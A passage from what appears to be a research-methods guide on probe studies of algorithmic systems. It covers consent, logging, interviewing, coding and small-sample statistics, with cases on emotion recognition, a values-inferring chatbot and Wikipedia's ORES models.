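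| Operators | The recruiter who sees the score | How scores enter into decisions | How often the scores are wrong |
| Developers | The team that trains the model | Why the system has the labels it has | How people outside the team understand those labels |

Howell and colleagues put participants in the position of the people affected, but at much lower risk, since the form showed each person only their own readings and nothing depended on those readings. Participants were therefore imagining the situation when they talked about employers or the police.

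The team recruited through social media, newsletters and flyers, and met participants over Zoom so that people could join from anywhere in the United States. Even so, all 22 were under 40 and at least 16 were students. One had run a company that produced training data for AI. Another wrote, before joining, that such systems were biased towards white people and that she would love to help make the research more diverse. People who volunteer for a study of a controversial technology often have opinions about it already, so it is worth asking at sign-up, as this team did, what they have heard about it and what experience they have with it.

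Many researchers recruit from their own workplaces or networks. The 16 people in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* came from a mailing list at one large software company. *From Perception to Action* (2026), a five-day study of ways to make chatbot users aware of energy use, drew its 11 participants from the researchers' own networks. Recruiting this way is quick and may be good enough for finding faults in a tool. But friends and colleagues may be reluctant to criticise, which is a serious drawback when researchers want criticism.

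### What to tell participants

Each participant in the emotion recognition study first met one-to-one with the researchers, who explained the study's aims, answered questions and obtained consent. They also described how emotion recognition works, where organisations use it, and its benefits and risks. The university's ethics board had approved the study.

People need some of this information to give consent, but as with Biometric Mirror, their later criticisms may partly repeat what the researchers told them. Howell and colleagues do not report asking participants, before giving this explanation, whether they approved of the technology, so it is hard to tell which opinions changed.

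Researchers can withhold some information from participants. *DataCrumb* (Shalawadi, Hvítklett and colleagues, 2026) placed a cookie-shaped device in three student homes for three days each. The device lit up and beeped when it blocked a request from the home network to a known tracking service. Participants knew it would respond to data flows on their network, but the researchers didn't tell them exactly what each signal meant because they wanted to see how participants would interpret the signals. Withholding these details was reasonable because they didn't affect the risk. But participants can't properly consent unless they know what a tool records, who will see the records and whether the output might be upsetting.

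Deciding when to tell people that a tool uses AI is harder. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a 28-day field study of personalised health messages, learning this changed how participants saw the system. A team that wants reactions to the messages alone may prefer to wait, but it should get the ethics board's agreement and tell participants at the start that a fuller explanation will follow.

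The consent form in *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of an AI companion called Lita, was unusually complete. It listed all the data the researchers would collect, including "thoughts" that Lita generated but did not send. Participants could stop or ask for their data to be deleted at any time, and could type commands to see what Lita remembered about them or to reset its memory. These safeguards mattered more than usual because the researchers worked at a private company with no ethics board. All nine colleagues they invited agreed to take part, perhaps out of enthusiasm or perhaps because it is awkward to turn down a colleague.

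A probe can also collect data about people who never agreed to take part. The device in the DataCrumb study monitored the whole home network, and one participant lived with a roommate. The emotion recognition form asked for a photograph of the surroundings, which could easily include strangers. In studies like these, researchers should ask everyone in the household for consent and tell participants to keep other people out of their pictures. They should also check the law, since the European Union's AI Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, according to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which examines an art installation that reads viewers' faces.

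### Handing over the tool

Participants usually need a demonstration and some practice. In the study of the writing tool, they spent an hour trying out four ready-made AI helpers and writing a short essay. Examples prevent confusion, but they also suggest what the tool is for. The researchers reduced this effect in one place by not preselecting any of the options for when a helper should step in, so participants had to choose for themselves.

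A study should last long enough for the thing of interest to happen. Three days were enough for the DataCrumb device, which went off eight to fifteen times a day. A week gave participants in the emotion recognition study a variety of moods, places and lighting. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients for four weeks to see how they used chatbots alongside visits to doctors. A longer study also gives the novelty time to wear off, but more people may drop out.

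Researchers often set a minimum amount of use, which affects what the log can show. The writing study required at least four sessions in the week, and 15 of the 16 participants completed exactly four. Their log is good evidence of what people do in a session, but it gives almost no indication of how often they would choose to use the tool. Howell and colleagues asked each person for about ten entries and received from a few to more than 15. A looser request like this shows people's interest slightly better, but leaves less material from some of them. The researchers who followed patients contacted anyone who missed more than three days of diary entries in a row.

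### Why the tool stays the same

Howell and colleagues kept the probe fixed during the trial, following Hutchinson and colleagues' rule. They also left Morphcast's display as its makers had designed it, including odd labels such as "longing", because they wanted to know how people react to an existing product.

Changing the software halfway through the study would have made later entries hard to compare with earlier ones, especially since participants also change how they use a tool. One man noticed that the readings were worse in dim light and began to photograph himself in brighter places. If the software had also changed, it would have been hard to tell whether the light or the new software had affected the readings.

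The team should leave the tool unchanged during the study, with two exceptions. It should repair any fault that stops people using the tool, and it must change or switch off a tool that is harming someone. It should record what it changed and when. A short pilot beforehand will catch many of the faults.

If a probe is built on a commercial service, the company may also update its model during the study without the researchers' knowledge. Researchers can check for this by submitting the same few test photographs on the first and last days and comparing the readings.

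### What to record

Participants were asked to include a photograph of their surroundings on the emotion recognition form so that they could later remember the moment. A good test for anything a team plans to record is whether it will help someone reconstruct what happened.

Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 25 studies with children and families, published from 2002 to 2022. Eighteen aimed to learn about people's lives and wishes, and seven explored technology that people might use in the future. Participants kept diaries in nine studies, wrote short notes in eight and took photographs in eight. Researchers analysed written text in 16 studies, automatic logs in six and photographs in five. They asked for drawings in six studies but analysed them in only two, so some drawings probably went unused.

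These counts are approximate. For example, the review gives 16 studies for written text but lists only 14. It also left out studies in which a researcher was present while people used the probe. The review is a fair guide to how researchers run probes in homes, but a less useful one for algorithmic systems, where an automatic log is often the only record of what the system showed each person.

Logs can contain a great deal of personal data, and researchers have several ways to limit this.

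- **Record less.** The energy study logged the length of each prompt and answer, the chosen settings and visits to a dashboard. A prompt's length reveals far less about someone than its words.
- **Ask people to leave things out.** The writing tool logged keystrokes, so the researchers told participants not to enter confidential or sensitive information. This is easy to do, but it relies on everyone being careful, and it rules out the private writing in which people may most object to an AI helper.
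- **Let people choose what to hand over.** In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), 16 students picked out some of their own recent chatbot conversations and copied them into a document. They knew exactly what they were sharing, but could leave out anything embarrassing.
- **Ask each time.** Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, kept participants' browsing records on their own computers and asked for permission to copy a limited period when it became relevant. Participants could also pause the recording or exclude websites. Three of the eight still wanted finer control, such as approving individual addresses.

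Removing names does not make a photograph of a face anonymous. Researchers should therefore ask separately for consent to take part and consent to publish pictures.

Anonymity also limits analysis. The questionnaire in the Lita study was anonymous, so the researchers could not compare each person's answers about the companion with their log. With only nine colleagues taking part, anonymity was probably still the right choice, since a few linked answers could have identified someone.

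### When to ask for a response

Participants in the emotion recognition study decided when to make an entry. This fits easily into daily life, but people tend to choose convenient moments, and few are likely to photograph themselves in the middle of an argument. The alternative is to prompt them. The chatbot in *Having Lunch Now* (2025) started a conversation about plans every morning and another about the day every evening, for 14 weekdays. Fixed times suit a study of routines, but participants' memory of something that happened at noon may have faded by the evening.

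Gebreegziabher and colleagues used a browser extension, BITE, that prompted participants in response to events. When it detected that a participant had asked a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, it asked them to rate the answer. If an email on the same topic with very similar wording appeared later, BITE asked them to rate the answer again. In two weeks, eight people had 182 such conversations and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of those 71 cases and fell in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

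A single rating at the end of a conversation would not have shown this. But the statistical evidence is weak. The researchers tested five qualities, and only the change in trust was significant (p = 0.045). If nothing had changed, the chance of at least one significant result in five independent tests would still be more than one in five. The software also did not capture conversations on phones, and it sorted only 77% of conversations correctly in a separate test.

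Prompts can change opinions too. One participant said the repeated questions had made her notice how readily chatbots agree with people, and she became more critical of them. This effect, called reactivity, could explain part of the fall in trust. Payment also affects participation. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid $40 plus bonuses for regular check-ins and full answers, up to $100 in total, so a complete diary in their study is not a sign of enthusiasm.

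### When the output upsets someone

Morphcast repeatedly labelled one participant in the emotion recognition study as disgusted. He wasn't, and he began to wonder whether the software was calling him disgusting. He found this offensive and suspected racial bias. Another man who kept getting the same label thought, "this is just my face". A third, whose ordinary expression was labelled "suspicious" and "distrustful", said it would be scary if the police received such readings. He had been in trouble at school because of how he looked to a teacher, though he hadn't done anything.

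Howell and colleagues expected errors because they had tried the system themselves, and they wanted participants to see those errors. They reduced the risk by showing people only their own readings and by making them submit each photograph deliberately, so nobody was under constant observation. These precautions are sensible, but they don't help someone who gets the label "disgust" every day for a week. A team running a similar study could warn people beforehand that some labels are unflattering, read the first entries within a day or two, and give participants someone to contact. It should also decide in advance what would lead it to stop the study. Howell and colleagues recommend that developers remove or rename such labels, or show them only when the system is more confident.

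Deciding whether to intervene is harder when the output could lead someone to do something dangerous. In the four-week study of patients, the team gave participants no corrections or guidance, whatever the chatbot had told them, which kept the record close to everyday use. But a researcher may learn from a diary that a patient is about to follow bad medical advice, and saying nothing then is difficult to defend. Before the first diary arrives, the team needs a rule for when to step in, and participants should know whether anyone is checking their entries for safety.

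### Interviewing people about their own records

People asked a week later what they thought of a tool usually give a general impression. Howell and colleagues showed participants their earlier entries and asked how they had felt at the time and how the software had interpreted them. The interviewers in the writing study did much the same with participants' diary entries, logs and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of suggestions.

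It is best to begin the interview with an open question, because discussing the records first can steer the conversation. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a two-week study of a companion program that infers emotions, has a useful set of questions. The interviewers asked about a moment when the program's response was surprising, and whether its readings had become more or less accurate over time. They also asked about suggestions that had seemed reasonable but that the person had not followed, because the reasons for that can't be found in a log.

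An interviewer can pick some entries that the person rated highly for accuracy and some that they rated poorly, so that the conversation doesn't become one-sided.

Participants can prepare material themselves. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), participants recorded one- to two-minute videos showing how they had used AI, and the researchers then visited them at home or at work. In a later interview, the researchers asked participants to respond to their first interpretations. This lets people correct misunderstandings, although some will agree out of politeness.

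Ibrahim and colleagues report that participants helped interpret their own material in 19 of the 25 studies (the review's list has 18), usually by explaining it in an interview. In one study, families saw their sleep records on a shared screen at home and discussed them. In most of the studies, though, the researchers had made the probe on their own, so participants had no say in the questions.

### What the emotion recognition study found

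Participants criticised the idea behind the technology. Several pointed out that a face does not always show what a person feels, and that people can fake expressions. One said that a pupil who looks unhappy in class may be unhappy about something outside school. Another doubted that software could detect an emotion as complex as guilt from a face.

They also suggested what might make the readings less accurate, including dim light, glasses and make-up. Some suspected bias. A participant with a beard guessed that the system had been trained on too few Indian men like him, and a participant on the autism spectrum remarked that few autistic people develop such software. Participants' guesses sometimes conflicted. Two people thought their glasses affected the readings, while a third found that even sunglasses made no difference.

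Several people got the same wrong reading over and over, usually "neutral", "sad", "disgust" or "suspicious". One woman already knew that she had a "resting upset face" and blamed the software for making the same mistake as her friends. Another concluded that the software was not really wrong and that her face simply looked sad, which she had not realised before. A third said the readings made her doubt herself.

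Earlier research had asked people about emotion recognition without letting them try it. A survey of more than 3,500 people, for example, found that most accepted it in advertising but not in hiring. First-hand use added detail about when the software seems to fail, and showed that a wrong label can feel like an insult or change how someone sees their own face.

The evidence for participants' general criticisms is weaker. Howell and colleagues note that many match problems experts had already identified, and take this as a sign that the method works. But participants could also have picked up these criticisms from the news or the introductory meeting. The researchers had not planned an audit and realised only afterwards that participants had been doing an informal one. They did not publish the accuracy ratings as figures, so the study gives no error rate.

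Later work supports some of what participants suspected. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) tested a different system on people who watched a pedestrian cross in front of an automated car. The software classified 15 of the 24 people in the analysis as "neutral" throughout. The researchers excluded eight others, some because their ratings were inconsistent and some because the software could not read their faces reliably, for reasons including glasses and skin tone. So Morphcast is not the only system that constantly reads people as "neutral" or has trouble with glasses.

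*The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026) describes an art installation that measures the curve of a viewer's smile, compares it with a threshold and delivers a verdict. Viewers don't report how they feel. This may make the installation more provocative than the phone form, but it leaves a researcher with nothing to compare the verdict with.

### Taking the tool away

Participants may have come to depend on the tool by the time the researchers have their data. The emotion recognition form was easy to give up because nobody needed it. The DataCrumb device blocked tracking requests, so participants lost some protection once it was gone, and they would need to know that. A writing assistant or an emotional companion could be harder to give up.

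*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) shows how to study the period after the tool is removed. The researchers asked people who relied heavily on chatbots to go without them for four days and write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. They collected 200 entries and then interviewed the participants. A probe study could do something similar on a smaller scale, with a short follow-up a few days after the tool is removed, when people may notice what they had been using it for.

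Researchers should tell participants at the start when the study will end. Participants need time before then to save anything they have made with the tool, and afterwards they need instructions for removing the software and withdrawing its access to their camera or browser. Researchers should also say which data they will keep, for how long, and the deadline for requesting deletion.

The last meeting is also the time to address what people concluded about themselves from the tool. The woman who decided that her face looks sad based this on the output of a single commercial system. An interviewer can explain that another system might classify her face differently, and that neither result would show how she feels.

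## Analysing what participants did and said

At the end of a trial, researchers may have logs, diaries, photographs and hours of recorded interviews. Before analysing any of it, they need to decide whether to use it as inspiration for designs or as evidence about the people who produced it. This decision limits what they can claim, and researchers have argued about it since the first cultural probes.

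### Inspiration or evidence

Gaver and colleagues used probes as a source of inspiration. After the 1999 probes, they gave a second set, the Domestic Probes, to the first 20 people who answered a small advertisement. One item was a voice recorder to use on waking from a vivid dream. It recorded for ten seconds, and the person could not replay or edit the recording. The chapter *Probes*, by Boehner and colleagues including Gaver, reports that the designers displayed the returned materials in their studio and discussed them, but did not systematically compare or summarise them. One design that followed was the Drift Table, a coffee table with a small window showing aerial views of the English countryside, which drift according to the weight on the table. The designers believed the probes had been invaluable, but thought it impossible to trace a path from the returned materials to the designs.

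Gaver and colleagues argued that this uncertainty was useful. Designers set odd tasks, volunteers guess what the designers want, and the designers guess what the answers mean. When an answer is ambiguous, as a ten-second account of a dream is, nobody can claim to know what the volunteer was thinking. The designers have to use their own experience to make sense of the person, and revise their view when colleagues disagree. Gaver and colleagues feared that clear questions would bring back what researchers already knew, and that a summary would lose the unusual details most likely to give someone an idea.

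An analyst who takes this position can claim that the returns helped to produce an idea and argue that the idea is good. According to the chapter, such probes need not be representative or even accurate. But an analyst who relies on this can't then report what the volunteers think about their homes. The position is also hard to test, because nobody knows which ideas the designers would have had without the probes.

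Many social scientists instead used probes to gather information. In *How Probes Work*, Graham, Rouncefield and colleagues quote Crabtree and colleagues, who used probes in a community care facility to learn about people's routines and practical worries, and who described their main concern as "informational". Analysts who take this position can make claims about participants' lives, but those claims must meet the usual standards of evidence.

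Most of the roughly 90 papers that Boehner and colleagues reviewed in 2007 used probes in this way. One team, for example, used them to learn which routes people took through a city before trying out a wearable system for making music there, and could then check whether the system changed the routes. Another team turned a group discussion of mobile messaging into four design requirements.

The reviewers objected that many researchers had reduced probes to a technique for collecting data. They distinguished between interpretation as responding to what a participant has expressed, as in a conversation, and interpretation as trying to establish its one true meaning. Many papers attempted the second with fragments that could not support it. Researchers sent out cameras with plain instructions, such as to photograph a favourite spot in the house, and presented the resulting themes as true of users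 in general. Counting such fragments makes them look more complete than they are. Many papers also failed to explain how the researchers drew their conclusions from what participants sent back.

Boehner and colleagues asked researchers who change the original cultural probes method to explain why their own version works, since they can't rely on the original's reputation. An analyst may therefore make claims about people, provided the study's own procedure supports them. Technology probes are fairly well placed to support such claims, because Hutchinson and colleagues required logs and interviews from the start.

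Graham and colleagues thought the dispute was exaggerated. They described a care worker, Sam, who kept a photo diary and a message book for a week at the same facility. Sam took 29 photographs, including one of the main office captioned "THE NERVE CENTRE", and then discussed what they meant in an interview. Sam had not realised how much information the staff exchanged, and the researchers learned that a digital noticeboard would need to keep certain telephone numbers permanently visible. They got both an understanding of Sam's work and a design idea from the same photographs. On this view, an analyst can claim to understand one person's situation, having worked it out with that person, but this does not show how many other care workers would say the same.

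For *How Design Researchers Interpret Probes*, Çerçi, Cecchinato and Vines (2021) interviewed 12 design researchers about what probes are for. The interviewees had used probes on subjects from food waste to refugee camps, though some adopted the word only when they wrote up the work, in a few cases because reviewers asked for it. Many valued a probe as a way to start a conversation, to show participants that the researchers had taken trouble over them, or to question how research usually treats people. An analyst who shares these aims can claim to have opened up a subject or challenged an assumption, but should say which assumption and how. The interviewees were self-selected, mostly worked in Europe, and were recruited from people who had cited the 1999 article, so their views are probably more thoughtful than those of the average user of probes.

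These positions conflict less if an analyst applies them to individual claims instead of whole studies. One odd remark is enough to justify trying a new design. Reporting what the participants thought requires a careful procedure, and reporting what people in general think requires a much larger and better-chosen sample.

### Twenty people and a chatbot called Day

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) shows both the procedure and its limits. The study examined how people react when an AI system tries to work out what matters to them in life. The researchers recruited 20 people aged 20 to 29 through their own networks. For about a month, the participants texted Day, a chatbot running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told Day to chat like a good friend and did not mention values in its instructions.

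Participants also filled in a 57-item questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It measures 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and personal security, with three statements for each. People rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement sounds like them.

In long video interviews, participants then judged three things that a language model had produced from their chats:

- **Extraction.** A map showed the topics they had discussed, grouped under headings such as work and leisure. Clicking on a topic brought up the messages behind it and the model's reasoning.
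- **Imitation.** The model answered five questions as if it were the participant, for instance on what the rich owe to society. Participants saw four unlabelled answers to each and rated how much they sounded like them. The model had written one from the chats, one from the questionnaire scores, one from random values and one as the person's opposite.
- **Explanation.** The model filled in the 57-item questionnaire on the participant's behalf and gave a reason for each rating, which the participant could compare with their own.

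Yun and colleagues call these three displays probes, but they are closer to interview materials, since participants used them only while a researcher was present. Day itself better fits the definition of a technology probe, because people used it in daily life for weeks.

### Build a timeline for each participant

The first step is to list everything known about one person in date order: their answers at sign-up, each time they used the tool, what it produced, any faults, and each conversation with a researcher. Analysts who instead sort the material by type, separating diaries from interviews for example, can easily miss how one event led to the next.

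Graham and colleagues describe a young couple in Melbourne who kept diaries and a scrapbook for a seven-week study of intimacy. The two normally called or emailed each other six or seven times a working day. On day 7 they wrote that recording their messages had made them notice how many were trivial, and that they had begun to send fewer. On day 8 the diary had only four entries. They argued over a text message that never came, and several days of ill feeling followed. By day 34 they were discussing lunch and trains again.

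An average over seven weeks would have hidden this disruption. The dates suggest that keeping the diary reduced the couple's contact, an example of reactivity, and that they then found out how much their trivial messages mattered to them. Graham and colleagues treat the disruption as a finding, which is reasonable because the couple reported it themselves. But the timeline also shows that one partner was away on a training course, and that the other was busy at work and had an eye ulcer, so nobody can say how much of the trouble the diary caused.

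A timeline also shows how much material lies behind each person's results. In the study of Day, the "month" of use averaged 24 days from first chat to last and ranged from 7 to 52 days. Six people finished in under two weeks, and two had fewer than the eight sessions the researchers required. One participant sent 249 messages to Day and another only 70, so the model's description of the second person was based on much less material.

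### Compare what people did, what they said and what the system did

Next, the analyst puts three records of each important moment side by side. A participant's description of an output is not enough, since people misremember what a system showed them. This table compares the records for four of the questionnaire statements in *AI and My Values*.

| Statement | Participant's own rating | Model's prediction | Evidence from the chats | Participant's reaction |
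|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is important that the country is secure and stable | 5 | 2 | The subject never came up | Agreed with the model: "I just don't think about it" |
| It is important to be wealthy | 5 | 2 | The participant had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch | Called the reasoning "super forced" |
| It is important never to be shamed | 3 | 6 | The participant had joked about being "embarrassed to exist" | Said she didn't care much what others thought |
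| It is important to care for nature | 6 | 2 | The model made no connection with talk about meditation | Was surprised that it had missed the link |

The person who first rated national security 5 had sent only 70 messages. An analyst who had only the interview would count the model's prediction as correct, because he agreed with it, while one who had only the scores would count it as wrong by three points. Taking the messages, scores and interview together, the model most likely treated silence as indifference, and its fluent explanation then persuaded him to abandon his earlier answer. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's judgement over one's own.

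He may also have reconsidered, so it helps to look at the reasons people give. Another participant had rated caring for nature 5 and saw a prediction of 2. She found the prediction fair, explaining that she cared about nature but did little for it. She was drawing on what she knew about herself rather than simply agreeing with the screen.

The record of the system should include everything the participant saw. The display showed the model's confidence as 95% beside the prediction about shame, which was off by three points. A figure like that could easily sway someone who was unsure.

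### Code the interviews

Coding means attaching short labels to passages of a transcript so that the analyst can find and compare them. Two of the researchers in the Day study went through the transcripts line by line, labelled remarks about matters such as trust and privacy, and grouped the labels into themes. Çerçi and colleagues did much the same, with three people coding. Each label benefits from a definition, an example that fits and one that nearly fits. A separate label can identify remarks that repeat the tool's or the interviewer's words.

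If two people code the same passages separately, they can check how far they agree. For example, they might each mark 20 of 100 passages as "criticises the tool" and make the same decision on 80. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance. Two people who each marked 20% at random would both mark a passage 4% of the time and both leave it unmarked 64% of the time, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no better than chance, so these coders need a clearer definition of "criticises the tool".

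Yun and colleagues discussed the quotations they published until both coders agreed completely. This probably caught mistakes, but readers can't see which passages were hard to interpret. Reporting the kappa calculated before the discussion would have helped. Some researchers in the 2007 review used such agreement tests on deliberately ambiguous returns, but two coders can agree about a dream and both be wrong. The tests are better suited to interview answers, where the speaker had a chance to explain.

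Analysts should also count people, not just remarks, because a few talkative participants can make most of the comments on a topic. Yun and colleagues found 30 notable comments on the model's writing style, spread across all 20 participants.

### Look for exceptions and report disagreement

When a pattern emerges, the analyst should write it down as a sentence and look for people who don't fit. One plausible account of the Day study is that people accept an AI's portrait of them if they already believed that messages reveal a person's character. Yun and colleagues had measured this belief beforehand by asking participants to imagine reading a stranger's private messages and say whether they would then know the person quite well. Eight said yes, four said no and eight gave mixed answers.

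Later, participants saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model's predictions, and chose the better one. Five chose the model's chart, including three who had said yes to the earlier question, which fits the account. But the other five who had said yes chose the questionnaire chart, and one person who had said no, because messages show only someone's "internet persona", chose the model's chart. The account is weak at best, and quoting only the three would have made it look convincing.

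Exceptions can also reveal a fault in the measure. One participant gave top marks both to the answer written in his voice and to the answer written as his opposite, and explained that they didn't contradict each other. The ratings therefore don't always show which view a person holds. Another participant praised the model's chart as better than the one from his own survey, yet the published list of final choices records that he preferred the survey. He may have changed his mind, or someone may have made an error in the notes. An analyst who finds such a conflict should check the recording and, if that doesn't settle it, report the conflict.

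The analysis should cover missing material as well as what participants returned. Sam left the diary's section for design ideas empty, which may mean that the task was unclear or that Sam had no time.

A report on a probe study should say how many participants held each view, describe at least one participant who disagreed, and explain how the themes changed during the analysis. Çerçi and colleagues write that they settled on five themes, but they present four. They may have merged two or dropped one, and readers can't tell which.

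### Where predictions and self-reports diverged

The model's rating matched the participant's own exactly in 30.1% of cases and came within one point in 63.6%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because two people choosing at random on a six-point scale would come within one point 44% of the time. Of the 36 possible pairs of ratings, six are identical and ten are one point apart.

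The figure is even harder to interpret because real answers are not random. If nearly everyone says that thinking for themselves is important, a model can get close by always guessing a high number. Yun and colleagues therefore also calculated a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large misses more than small ones. The table shows the two best kappa values and four of the worst.

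| Value | Predictions within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Wealth | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Independent thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

Three-quarters of the time, the model's rating for independent thought was within one point of the participant's, but the model could barely tell which participants valued it more than others. It was better at telling participants apart on humility, although it came within one point less often. The weighted kappa averages about 0.25 across all 19 values. The percentages correspond to 63 ratings per value, but 20 people answering three statements each would give 60. Yun and colleagues may have included an extra person, which would hardly change the results.

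Yun and colleagues found that the model tended to overestimate how much participants valued independence and to underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. They suspect this came from its training data. The model also confused being ashamed of oneself with caring about one's public image. Its answers to the three statements about wealth were inconsistent because it treated being rich, having the power that money brings and owning expensive things as separate matters. Participants' answers were fairly consistent.

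However, some of the divergence came from the questionnaire. At least two participants realised that they had misread some statements. A Korean participant thought that people from her country tend to choose the middle of a scale, and said she would give stronger answers another time. Another participant hesitated over "secure and stable" because agreeing might make her sound like a Republican. A gap between the two ratings therefore doesn't show which one is wrong. Still, when participants compared the charts without labels, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire.

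### What 13 out of 20 can show

After the interviews, 13 of the 20 participants, or 65%, agreed that AI systems can understand human values. The Wilson interval estimates the range of shares in the wider population that are compatible with such a result. It is more reliable for small samples than the simple margin of error used above for the invented Wikipedia audit, which would shrink to zero if all 20 people agreed. The formula is:

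(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample (0.65), n is the number of people (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval's midpoint is 0.626 and its margin is 0.193, so it runs from about 43% to 82%. Even if Yun and colleagues had drawn their participants at random, believers could be a minority of the population or a large majority. The same calculation gives wide ranges for their other results.

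| Result | People out of 20 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the map of topics was accurate | 18 | 90% | 70–97% |
| Worried about companies making value profiles | 17 | 85% | 64–95% |
| Agreed that AI can understand human values | 13 | 65% | 43–82% |
| Agreed that AI can have human values | 7 | 35% | 18–57% |
| Preferred the model's chart to their own | 5 | 25% | 11–47% |

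Some conclusions still hold. For example, it would be surprising if most people in such a population thought the map inaccurate. And because the same people answered the questions about understanding and having values, at least six of them must have thought that AI can understand but can't have values.

Narrowing the interval takes many more people. If the observed share were still 65%, the interval would be 54% to 75% with 80 people and 60% to 70% with 320. Studies that interview each participant at length can rarely be that large.

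Small studies can also miss opinions altogether. If one person in ten holds a certain view, the chance that none of 20 randomly chosen participants holds it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 12 participants it is 28%. If nobody in a study of 20 raises a concern, as many as 14% of the population could still share it, at 95% confidence.

All these figures assume a random sample, which the Day study did not have. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that people in their twenties who agree to text a chatbot for weeks think differently from everyone else.

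Yun and colleagues studied perceived alignment, which they distinguish from actual alignment, and they warn that a persuasive explanation can sway someone whether or not it is accurate. The 13 reported their own belief about AI. They may have believed it because the model described them well, or because it wrote in their style, quoted their messages back to them and gave a plausible reason for everything. Answers written from random values still averaged between 3.35 and 3.70 out of 6 for sounding like the participant, partly because they were agreeable and vague.

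The 13 participants who agreed after the study may include some who already agreed before it, so the figure doesn't show how many people the study convinced. Participants answered the question both times, and reporting the change for each person would show how many changed their answer in either direction.

Accurate predictions would not prove understanding either, because a model that knew only how people in their twenties usually answer would do well on some values. To test for this, researchers could have the model predict each participant's answers from someone else's chats. If those predictions were nearly as accurate, the model had learned little about the individual. Researchers could also check whether the 13 received better predictions than the other seven. If they didn't, accuracy probably isn't what convinced them.

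## What auditing tools have revealed about how people judge algorithms

Nobody has yet published how editors used ORES-Inspect, but researchers have given people other working tools for checking a model and recorded how they used them. The earliest evidence comes from ORES itself, which Halfaker and Geiger thought of as a kind of cultural probe. They built no interface for auditing it, but after each new model or large change, they asked the model's users to look for mistakes. Wikipedia's volunteers worked out their own ways of doing so.

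### Mistakes that insiders recognise

The Italian Wikipedia was one of the first after the English one to get an ORES model for detecting vandalism. An editor with the username Rotpunkt set up a page where patrollers could list harmless edits that the model had wrongly flagged. Within hours, editors were sorting the list under their own headings, including one for corrections to the verb "to have". In Italian, *ha* means "has". The developers had put "ha" on a list of informal words because elsewhere it usually means laughter, and most non-English Wikipedias get some vandalism in English. They removed "ha" from the Italian word list but kept "hahaha", and the new model did clearly better. The developers thought they might never have found the fault without the editors.

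Soon after ORES launched, other editors reported that it was biased against people without accounts. The developers tested this by having the model rescore the same edits as if unregistered people had made them. In this test, the type of model they were using flagged nearly all the edits as damaging, while a newer type could still tell good edits from bad. The developers switched to the newer type, and this reduced the bias, but the later comparison with Revert Risk showed that some remained.

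Editors can also object to a model that does well on its tests. The Basque Wikipedia used ORES to rate the quality of articles. After a year, an editor noticed that it gave too much weight to category links. When the developers removed that signal, the model's test scores fell slightly, but editors said its ratings were closer to their own idea of quality.

People who are affected by a decision may blame the wrong part of the system. Spanish-speaking editors filled the ORES team's discussion pages with questions about why ORES rated their edits poorly. The cause was PatruBOT, a volunteer's program that automatically reverted any edit whose ORES score passed a cut-off, which was far too low. Editors collected the bot's mistakes on wiki pages and agreed that there were too many, and a volunteer administrator blocked it. The editors discussed examples and did not need the technical terms for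 error rates. Another bot later took over the work with a stricter cut-off.

Halfaker and Geiger chose these cases to show that ORES worked as they had hoped, and they don't say how many reports had no effect. The cases are good evidence of how experienced editors look for errors, but weak evidence of how often such reports change a model.

### When editors disagree about the right answer

The volunteers who labelled training data for ORES worked alone, one person per edit. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024), a team that included Halfaker, built *Wikibench* to let editors label edits together. They added a small form to the page where patrollers already compare an edit with the previous version. Patrollers could mark whether the edit was damaging and whether it was made in good faith, and could say if they were unsure.

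Each person who labeled an edit in Wikibench gave it an individual label that only they could change. Each edit also had a primary label, which was meant to express the group's view and which anyone could change. The tool did not set the primary label by majority vote, because Wikipedians prefer to settle disputes by discussion.

Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. When more than one person labelled an edit, they usually agreed. If they disagreed and were unsure, the edit was probably ambiguous, but if they were sure of their labels, they probably had different standards. One edit of the second kind split a link in two. Some participants said that this broke the style guidelines, while others said that it made the text easier to read and that the guidelines were not compulsory.

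Some disagreements arose because one editor knew something another didn't. One editor saw nothing wrong with adding a picture to an article about a Southeast Asian coffee until an editor in Singapore explained that the picture showed a company logo and so infringed copyright.

Two editors disagreed about whether adding more links to an article was damaging. One thought it was, because the links made the article harder to read. The other agreed that there were too many but said this was "not really damaging the article". The researchers had defined the label only by asking whether an edit causes damage, which did not settle the question, so the participants wrote a fuller definition. They decided to compare the page after the edit with the page before it, not with what a better editor might have done. An edit that made the page neither better nor worse would count as not damaging.

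Under the old definition, two careful editors could give the same edit opposite labels and neither would be wrong. This is a problem for any audit that counts errors against a list of correct answers. The result depends on when the auditors decided what they were looking for, and they may be able to decide only after seeing some hard cases.

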